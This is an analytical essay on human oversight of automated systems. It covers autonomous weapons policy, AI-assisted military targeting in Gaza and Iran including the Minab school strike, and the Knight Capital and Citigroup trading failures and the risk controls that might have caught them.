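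The directive backs up the phrase with engineering rules. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input. Senior officials must normally review a new autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces receive it. Certain defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

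The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, so an American weapon like the Harpy could comply if it passed the tests and the review. The rules about time and area are useful because they tie the weapon's behaviour to the conditions the commander had in mind. They help less when the weapon mislabels a target, since it can attack the wrong vehicle within the permitted time and area.

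In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo ordering the armed forces to adopt AI much faster. In it he also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid uses the law allows. The memo affects which software the Pentagon can buy and how quickly, but it did not change the directive's requirements for weapons. Sari was still citing the 2023 version of the directive in August 2026.

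The directive is a department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of making a change, so legislators can object only after the change has taken effect.

### Human preselection in the UN definition

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. A group of government experts has spent years trying to define a lethal autonomous weapon.

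The group's draft of 5 June 2026 defines such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the human operating it. Under a sub-paragraph, a weapon still meets this definition if a person determined the set of potential targets or their characteristics beforehand, but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

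The first half of that rule goes back to *Rolling text* (2025), the previous draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems. Under the definition, approving a category of target does not count as choosing the target. Without this provision, a government could have argued that a Harpy is not autonomous because an officer had approved the category of hostile radars.

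The second half of the definition exempts a missile that a crew fires at a radar they have already found. It also seems to exempt the SPICE-250 in its standard use, when the pilot assigns each bomb a target. The definition would cover the same bomb if an air force sent it to search for any target of a certain type.

The phrase "group of targets" could have reopened the loophole, because a government might call all enemy armour in a region a group. The experts' chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded a narrower understanding at their last session, in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, the phrase means a grouping that the personnel themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses the objects within a category still falls under the definition. This understanding matches the Pentagon's example of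 a tank formation, but it leaves open what happens if the formation scatters before the weapon arrives.

The chair also said that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. This is hard to reconcile with an exemption that depends on what people did before a particular attack. A SPICE-250 that can choose a second target would have the relevant capability on every flight, even when the pilot had assigned each bomb its target. Governments may interpret the text differently in such cases.

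Some delegations also objected to the "and" joining the draft's three verbs, which means a weapon must identify, select and engage targets by itself to meet the definition. If selecting means giving final approval, a government could keep a weapon outside the definition by having someone rubber-stamp everything the machine proposes. These delegations preferred "and/or", while others feared that looser wording would cover homing missiles already in lawful use.

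Sari calls the concern valid but would solve it by dropping "identify" and defining "select" broadly to include finding and recognizing the target. A person who merely approved the machine's proposals would then have done only a small part of the selecting. This is an improvement, but it does not settle how much a person must do to have "determined" a specific target. A government could still say that the person at the screen determined each target by pressing the button. Preventing this would require a standard for the quality of the review, which the June definition lacks.

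The June draft also leaves the dispute between Sari and the ICRC unresolved. It calls for human judgement and control but not for constant, direct control. One clause requires "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which Sari finds could mean either that a person must make every legal assessment or only that a person must answer for the result.

### The November 2026 conference

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, after removing some of its stronger language. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, the chair says he deleted one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" for sounding like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last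 minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control.

According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated its interpretation of the report before the experts adopted it. Turkey read one paragraph as allowing a weapon to act by itself, for instance to navigate or defend itself, within limits that a person had approved for the mission beforehand. Turkey was ready to join the consensus on a text about human judgement while reading part of it as permission for standing authorizations.

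The member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Jurist reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the opening of treaty negotiations. The United States favoured voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gives a similar account of the outcome.

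Instead, the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The compromise moves the experts from listing possible elements to drafting an instrument, but the consensus rule still applies, so the governments that blocked a treaty in November can block one again in 2028.

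## AI-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

Decision-support software proposes a person or building to attack, and somebody must approve each strike before it goes ahead, whereas a Harpy picks its own target after launch. In 2024 Israeli officers alleged that approving a person for attack in Gaza had often taken about 20 seconds, which the Israeli military disputes. American forces relied heavily on similar software in the 2026 war with Iran, and they hit a school on the first day. The evidence suggests that outdated intelligence led to the strike, and accounts conflict on whether AI contributed.

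### From data to a strike

Systems differ, but a target that software finds usually passes through six stages:

1. Data. The software collects material such as phone records, satellite pictures, drone video and older intelligence reports.
2. Score. It compares each person or object with known examples and produces a number for how closely they match.
3. Threshold. Somebody decides how high the score must be for a person or object to count as a possible target.
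4. List. The software lists everything above the threshold, sometimes with a suggested weapon.
5. Approval. A person accepts or rejects each entry.
6. Strike. A crew attacks the approved target.

The threshold has a large effect on how much of the list is wrong. In a made-up example, a city has 500,000 adults, of whom 10,000 belong to an armed group. With the threshold at 90, the software lists 5,000 members and 500 other people, so one entry in eleven is wrong. An officer who wants more targets lowers the threshold to 80. The list now has 7,000 members and 3,000 other people, so almost one entry in three is wrong. Each entry looks the same to the reviewer as before, unless the screen shows the score and somebody has explained what it means.

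The officer who set the threshold made a decision about a category of people. The reviewer is supposed to decide about each person, but can do so only with information that the score does not already reflect. A reviewer who sees only a name and the word "militant" lacks that information, as does a soldier who sees only the label "hostile drone".

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, distinguishes software that displays what sensors and analysts have collected, leaving people to work out who is a lawful target, from software that does that work itself and presents a finished target. In the second case, human approval may become a "nominal input". Her title refers to a dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons. Villar thinks that refusing only fully autonomous use puts too much faith in a person's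 approval.

Her distinction is useful, but she overstates it when she argues that reviewers of machine-made targets cannot get the context they need. They can get it if the system lets them open the evidence behind a proposal and they have time to read it.

### The Lavender allegations

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*, published the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of a system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

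According to the investigation, engineers trained Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the groups' military wings. Signs of membership included sharing a messaging group with a known militant and changing phones often. The score at which a person became a target was not fixed, and one officer said the number of targets depended on where the army set it.

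About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender about 90 per cent accurate. It then approved wide use of the list. After that, one officer said, reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing. They mainly checked that the person was a man, because the militant groups had no women in their military wings.

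Checking that a target was male could catch only one kind of mistake. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. Many of these people were men and would have passed the check. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people were not militants. Lavender marked far more people than the army attacked in those weeks, so this figure is not a count of people killed.

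The army also combined the list with permissions that senior officers had given in advance. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks, the army allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. A second tool, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home. Sometimes he had left by the time the bomb fell. So a reviewer who approved his name had not necessarily judged who was in the house.

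The Israeli military denied much of what the officers said. It told the *Guardian* that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The military also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

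Later evidence supports part of the officers' account. The *Guardian* reported that month on a recording of a 2023 lecture by an Israeli colonel who ran data science and AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. He said the army had used software in Gaza in 2021 that started with known militants, searched for people who resembled them and ranked the results. He also said that people made the decisions. The lecture is hard to reconcile with a denial that the army used AI to identify militants, but it does not show what reviewers did after October 2023.

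The numbers for approval time and errors still rest on the officers' accounts. These are valuable because the officers had used the system themselves and six of them broadly agreed. But they may not have known the practice in every unit, and the 20-second figure could describe the worst weeks or the busiest desks. The army has not published its approval logs, which could settle much of the dispute.

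It is also hard to say whether Lavender was less accurate than the analysts it assisted, because there is no public error rate for targets they developed without it. But the pace did increase. The Cipher Brief cites reporting that the Israeli military went from identifying 10 targets in ten days to 100. An error rate that is tolerable for a short list that analysts study closely can lead to many more deaths if the list is ten times longer and nobody studies it.

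### Maven in the war with Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System. The data company Palantir built it under a Pentagon contract worth $1.3 billion, according to Air Force Times. At a Palantir conference on 12 March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how it was used against Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other sources into one view of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested a method of attack and which weapons to use.

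Maven covers more of the targeting process than Lavender allegedly did. It can help find a target, but it can also plan a strike on one that an analyst entered in a database years earlier. A statement that Maven "was used" in a strike therefore does not establish whether software chose the target.

The published figures on the number of targets are large and hard to reconcile. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, gives the same figure for targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours. If both were right, commanders would have approved nearly everything the software suggested. More likely, someone repeating the figure confused targets suggested with targets struck. The distinction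 matters because the gap between the two would be the first sign of how often people rejected a suggested target.

A third figure comes from a lawsuit over gas turbines at Elon Musk's company xAI. According to The New Republic's *Pentagon Used Elon Musk’s Notoriously Bad Grok AI to Bomb Iran*, Stanley stated that the military had used xAI's model Grok to fire "2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". The government was trying to get the lawsuit dismissed on national security grounds, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

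The volume of targets shows that reviewers were under pressure, but not how long any of them spent on a target. Dividing a day by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds each, but this doesn't measure the attention each target got, because Central Command, which ran the war, had reviewed targets before it began and many people worked at once.

Officials insist that people approve the strikes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. Target vetting, a separate step in which intelligence staff check the accuracy of the information behind a target, is optional. CNN notes that the law makes commanders responsible for these decisions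 but does not explicitly limit where AI may help with them.

None of this describes what the person approving a target sees on the screen, how long they have to decide, or how often they reject a proposed target. Hegseth's statement would be true whether a commander studied each target for an hour or approved a page of them at once.

American forces were also using Maven in the war before the Pentagon had finished formalizing its control of the system. A memo dated 9 March, which Bloomberg (2026) obtained, was to make Maven a permanent programme under the Army's management by the end of September. Officials expected this to allow rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability.

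Marijan cites an investigation by *The Independent* and the monitoring group Airwars that identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials have acknowledged using AI-assisted targeting. Their acknowledgement does not establish that the software caused his death.

### The strike on the Minab school

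On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the United Nations had earlier reported at least 175 dead. In July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a complete list of the dead and the number of munitions that hit the school were still unknown.

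American forces were attacking a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base that had once included the school building. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found that officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Washington Post (2026), citing an official and a person familiar with the targeting, also described a probable intelligence error.

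The error went uncorrected even though an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, according to a later *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarized by The Decoder. The analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that nobody had linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

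The military also had more recent warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that intelligence staff had repeatedly urged officials to re-verify old target information before the strike. The sources believed ignoring this advice contributed directly to the attack. It is unclear whether anyone at Central Command asked for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

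The satellite imagery was reportedly seven years old, but a wall had separated the school from the base for about a decade. If both dates are right, someone looking for the wall could have found it in the imagery, so the imagery's age may not excuse the mistake.

The database entry had come to work like a standing authorization. An analyst had once correctly classified the building as part of a military site. The classification stayed in place after the building became a school, and any officer who needed a target there could use it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the reliance on old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September the UN's fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

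### Whether AI played a part at Minab

Early accounts mostly blamed people rather than the software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said that officials had missed subtle changes in satellite images and that analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, also judged that human error was the key factor and Claude was unlikely to have been the primary cause.

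In October a Bloomberg report added "overreliance on AI" to the list of causes, alongside flawed intelligence and old imagery. In relaying the report, Crust News attributes this finding to the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, whereas Sing Tao USA's *五角大樓延後發布伊朗學校空襲報告* (2026) attributes it to Bloomberg's own inquiry. A conclusion by military investigators with access to the logs would be much stronger evidence than one a newsroom reached through anonymous sources.

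The phrase could describe several failures. Software might have proposed the school as a target after reading the old database entry, or it might only have matched an existing target with a missile. Officers might have trusted the system to catch outdated entries and so checked less carefully, which would be automation bias even if the software worked correctly. The campaign could also have moved too fast for vetting. All four are consistent with an intelligence error, so "human error" and "overreliance on AI" could both be correct explanations.

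On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. Anthropic supplied software to the military, but its chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used it to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

Lawmakers told CNN, in an account that Egypt Independent republished, that an officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial report on the strike in April and that Central Command then held it. In mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Until investigators publish what the software displayed and who approved the coordinates, the best-supported explanation is that people attacked a site based on an old record that nobody had properly rechecked. AI may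 have made that more likely, but the public evidence does not establish that it did.

### The September hearing and the revised doctrine

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They were concerned about software that identifies and recommends targets, as well as weapons that can attack by themselves (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both shorten the time in which a person can step in.

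A hurried reviewer may approve a target without authenticating it. An officer could approve the Minab coordinates just by seeing that the database listed a military site. Authenticating them required finding out whether the site was still military, which could have meant calling an analyst or getting a new satellite image. Software can shorten approval to seconds without making authentication any faster.

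Official policies do little to separate the two. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. These phrases, like the Pentagon's "appropriate" human judgment, set no minimum for the time or evidence a reviewer must have.

The Pentagon meanwhile revised its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance that all the armed services use. It approved the new version in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg revealed the change on 25 June. The text was not released at that time, so outsiders have had to rely on descriptions. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's explainer, interprets the revision as a move from approving each engagement to supervising strikes that AI begins. In that reading, the commander would watch for civilians and could veto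 a strike, perhaps with only a few seconds to do so.

If that is right, the doctrine moves people from in the loop to on the loop. This would be an important change but not a complete break, because Directive 3000.09 already allows people to be on the loop for autonomous weapons. But SoftwareSeni is a poor authority on a military text that the public cannot read. Doctrine can also describe what future forces might do without authorizing anyone to do it now.

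The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports that the Air Force has incorporated updates from the joint doctrine into its own targeting manual, including 50 revised definitions, and added requirements for reducing civilian harm. If those updates come from the April version, the revision covered much more than AI. The wording of one definition, such as that of "approval" or "engagement", could still determine whether SoftwareSeni's interpretation is correct.

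### The case for the tools, and the records that would test it

The best argument for AI in targeting is that people working without it make mistakes like the one at Minab. The school had its own website. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, which a program could have searched in seconds. Some targeting specialists want software to compare every target with public maps and send any mismatch to a person. A mismatch would give the reviewer a specific reason to stop the strike.

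The tools can also greatly reduce the number of people needed for targeting. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do targeting work comparable to that of some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends sending such tools to command centres during real operations, so that experienced users can develop good practices and report problems to the engineers.

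Experienced targeting staff are scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that grew into the present system, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. He said that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

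Whether the tools help depends on how commanders use the time saved. They can have the same staff examine each target more closely or approve more targets. The Israeli officers described the second choice. Commanders will tend to make that choice when each target takes less work to produce, especially at the start of a war, when they want to hit as much as possible before the enemy disperses.

Marijan wants governments to document decisions so that independent reviewers can trace them. A useful record would cover each proposed target.

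| What the record contains | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The source and date of each piece of evidence | Whether the target rested on an old entry that nobody had rechecked |
| The score, the threshold and any change to the threshold | Who made the list longer, and when |
| What the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the reviewer checked anything besides the software's conclusion |
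| The decision and the reason for it | How often reviewers rejected or questioned a proposal |
| What investigators later learned about the target | How often approved targets were wrong |

A rejection rate of 1 per cent could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers are not checking its proposals. To tell the difference, an independent team would have to re-examine a random sample of proposals, including rejected ones, without seeing the original decisions. It would also need a comparable sample of targets that analysts developed without the software. If the tools work as their supporters hope, the software's targets would contain fewer errors than the analysts' targets, and the logs would record reviewers spending longer on the doubtful ones.

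The military can keep such records and show them to inspectors, even though secrecy is a fair reason not to publish them during a war. The Pentagon has been cutting back some of the offices that might do this work. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month the war began (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). In August the department stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). According to an unreleased report described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (The Intercept, 2026), the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians has cut most of its jobs, given up a database of records, and been developing an AI assistant to speed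 up its work.

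## Automated trading: Knight Capital, Citigroup and the kill switch

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software sent millions of unintended orders. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares, entered $444 billion instead, and clicked past a window containing 711 warnings. Regulators have published what the software did in each case, what people could see, and how long they took to react, but nobody has published a comparable record for software that proposes targets.

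### Approving a strategy

A firm that trades automatically approves a strategy, which is a set of rules for what to buy or sell and when, and sets limits such as the largest order allowed. Software then sends the orders, sometimes thousands a second, without anyone reviewing each one.

European law regulates this kind of standing authorization. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires someone designated by senior management to authorize each new trading algorithm that sends orders, and each substantial update. Before using the algorithm, the firm must limit how many different securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and how many exchanges it can reach.

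Such software often splits up large orders. If a pension fund sold a million shares at once, the sale would push the price down, so its broker's software divides the whole order, called the parent, into many small "child" orders and releases them over several hours. A person decided on the parent order, but the software chooses the size and timing of each child order and has to track how many shares it has sold so that it stops at a million.

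In a supervisory briefing in February, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, rejected the argument that a firm's trading is not algorithmic if a trader must authorize every order before it leaves. ESMA (2026) reasons that if a computer determined the price, timing or quantity, a person's approval does not change that fact. Some delegations at the UN talks feared that governments would make an argument about weapons similar to the one ESMA rejected.

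### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, received parent orders from elsewhere in the firm and sent child orders to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, traced the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, which appear in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

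The old code was a function called Power Peg. It sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

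In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The engineers meant to replace Power Peg with the new code. They also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A server with the new code would send a flagged order to the new programme, but a server that still had the old code would start Power Peg.

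On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code on the eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system at Knight began sending emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled", naming the faulty code. It sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

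When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously for each parent it received, however many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because those servers still had Power Peg and flagged orders now started it there too.

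The staff had presumably blamed the new code because it was the most recent change, which is a sensible first guess when software fails. Reversing the latest change is often the right response, but here it removed the only thing keeping the old code inactive on those seven servers. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the trading without a correct diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for when to do that.

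Over about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

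Knight's managers had approved the new programme, but nobody had decided to bring back Power Peg. Knight had once approved Power Peg, though, and its code could still run. The old approval still had effects because nobody had removed it, as with the database entry for the school in Minab.

### A monitor that could not stop an order

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. They were using PMON, a monitoring tool that showed the firm's positions after trades had taken place. The unexplained trades went into a holding account, the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit.

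PMON did not display the limit, so the person watching had to know it already. It gave no automatic alert about the firm's exposure. On busy mornings its figures were late and inaccurate. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell where new ones were coming from.

PMON could not have stopped the orders even if it had worked perfectly, because it was not connected to the part of the system that sent them. Better information would have helped, but somebody still had to notice the position, work out which program was responsible, and have it disconnected. At the average rate that morning, each minute this took added nearly 90,000 trades and about $10 million in eventual losses.

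With a limit connected to order entry, software adds each order to the firm's existing positions before the order leaves the firm, and rejects it if the total exceeds a fixed ceiling. The software doesn't have to identify why the total is too high, so it would have stopped Power Peg even if no one remembered that Power Peg existed. The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. With 212 going in and millions coming out, even a crude comparison would have caught the fault within seconds.

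Knight already had some automatic controls. Certain strategies in one trading group shut down by themselves when their results went outside set limits. SMARS capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap did not apply to orders for the day's first auction that arrived before the opening, and the 212 orders were of that kind.

### Rule 15c3-5 and the chief executive's signature

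Knight was already supposed to have a connected limit under the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) sets out what a broker with direct access to an exchange must do.

A broker's controls must work before an order reaches the market. They have to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The rule lets the broker set the limits. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff call this choice a matter of "reasonable business judgment", but they expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a particular figure.

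The financial controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through a broker can't raise its own limit during the day. The broker may use software supplied by an exchange or another company, but it must investigate whether the software works rather than take the supplier's word.

The staff allow a person to do the checks only when a broker on an exchange floor takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the checks must be automatic. The reasoning is that a person can keep up with a human trader but not with a machine. Air defence crews with a few seconds to veto a shot have to check a machine in the way this rule is meant to prevent.

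The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" in place to comply. The SEC found the certificate defective because it did not say that Knight's controls met the rule's standard.

The wording was a drafting mistake. The chief executive had not noticed it and believed the certificate covered the controls themselves. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake, and they too believed Knight complied. A correctly worded certificate would therefore have been just as misleading.

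The fault was in the reviews behind the signatures. Knight's first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, an approach that can miss controls a firm lacks. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, or noted that PMON could not block an order. Employees disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

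Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, much as NORAD's test data had reached its live displays in 1979. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not consider whether other systems might also send bad orders.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was almost 40 times larger, which gave firms a much stronger reason than the penalty did to connect their limits to their orders.

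The rule still applied in July 2025, when the SEC asked for comments on extending the rule's record-keeping requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025). PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports the agency's estimate that about 500 brokers each spend some 160 hours a year on compliance. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has recently found firms that set unreasonable limits, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

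### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Trading systems use two kinds of limit. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block shows a warning and lets the trader continue. Citigroup's London business had both, but no hard block on the total value of a basket, a group of shares traded together.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, describes a trading error on the morning of 2 May, a public holiday in Britain. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

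The trader did check the total, but in a field that had failed. The field normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. That morning the price feed was unavailable, and the software used minus one as the price. The field therefore showed minus 58,000,000, and the trader was expecting 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

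At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings without scrolling down. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of large financial firms, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but because of the missing price data, its message said only that the system could not find the basket's total value.

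The trader overrode the soft warnings. A final confirmation window then showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The order went to a trading algorithm that would sell the shares in small pieces over the rest of the day. The FCA's figures show how much of the order each control stopped.

| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
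| Stopped by hard blocks on individual orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries before the trader cancelled the rest. A leading index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

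The trader approved the order at three successive screens, so a human was in the loop throughout. The first screen was falsely reassuring. The second made the useful information hard to find, and people who often see soft warnings learn to dismiss them. The third approval is harder to excuse, because the figure on the screen was more than 3,000 times the intended sale. But by then the trader had "confirmed" the size once and was probably treating the last window as a formality.

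The people who could have stopped the order after that also failed to. Because of staff leave, the desk that normally monitored the firm's own algorithmic orders had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. The second desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not act on them. When the market fell, its staff telephoned other desks and read the news to find out why, without at first suspecting Citigroup.

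A separate risk team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake through a different system, which measured the desk's overall exposure to the market. At 9:07 it showed a large and growing negative position where the trader expected a positive one. The system was useful because it calculated the position from the trades themselves instead of repeating what the trader had typed. Cancelling the order took several attempts and succeeded at 9:10:30.

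The FCA believed a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but nobody had extended it to London. Staff had also weakened a control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. They raised its threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed the change for over two years. At 5 per cent, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

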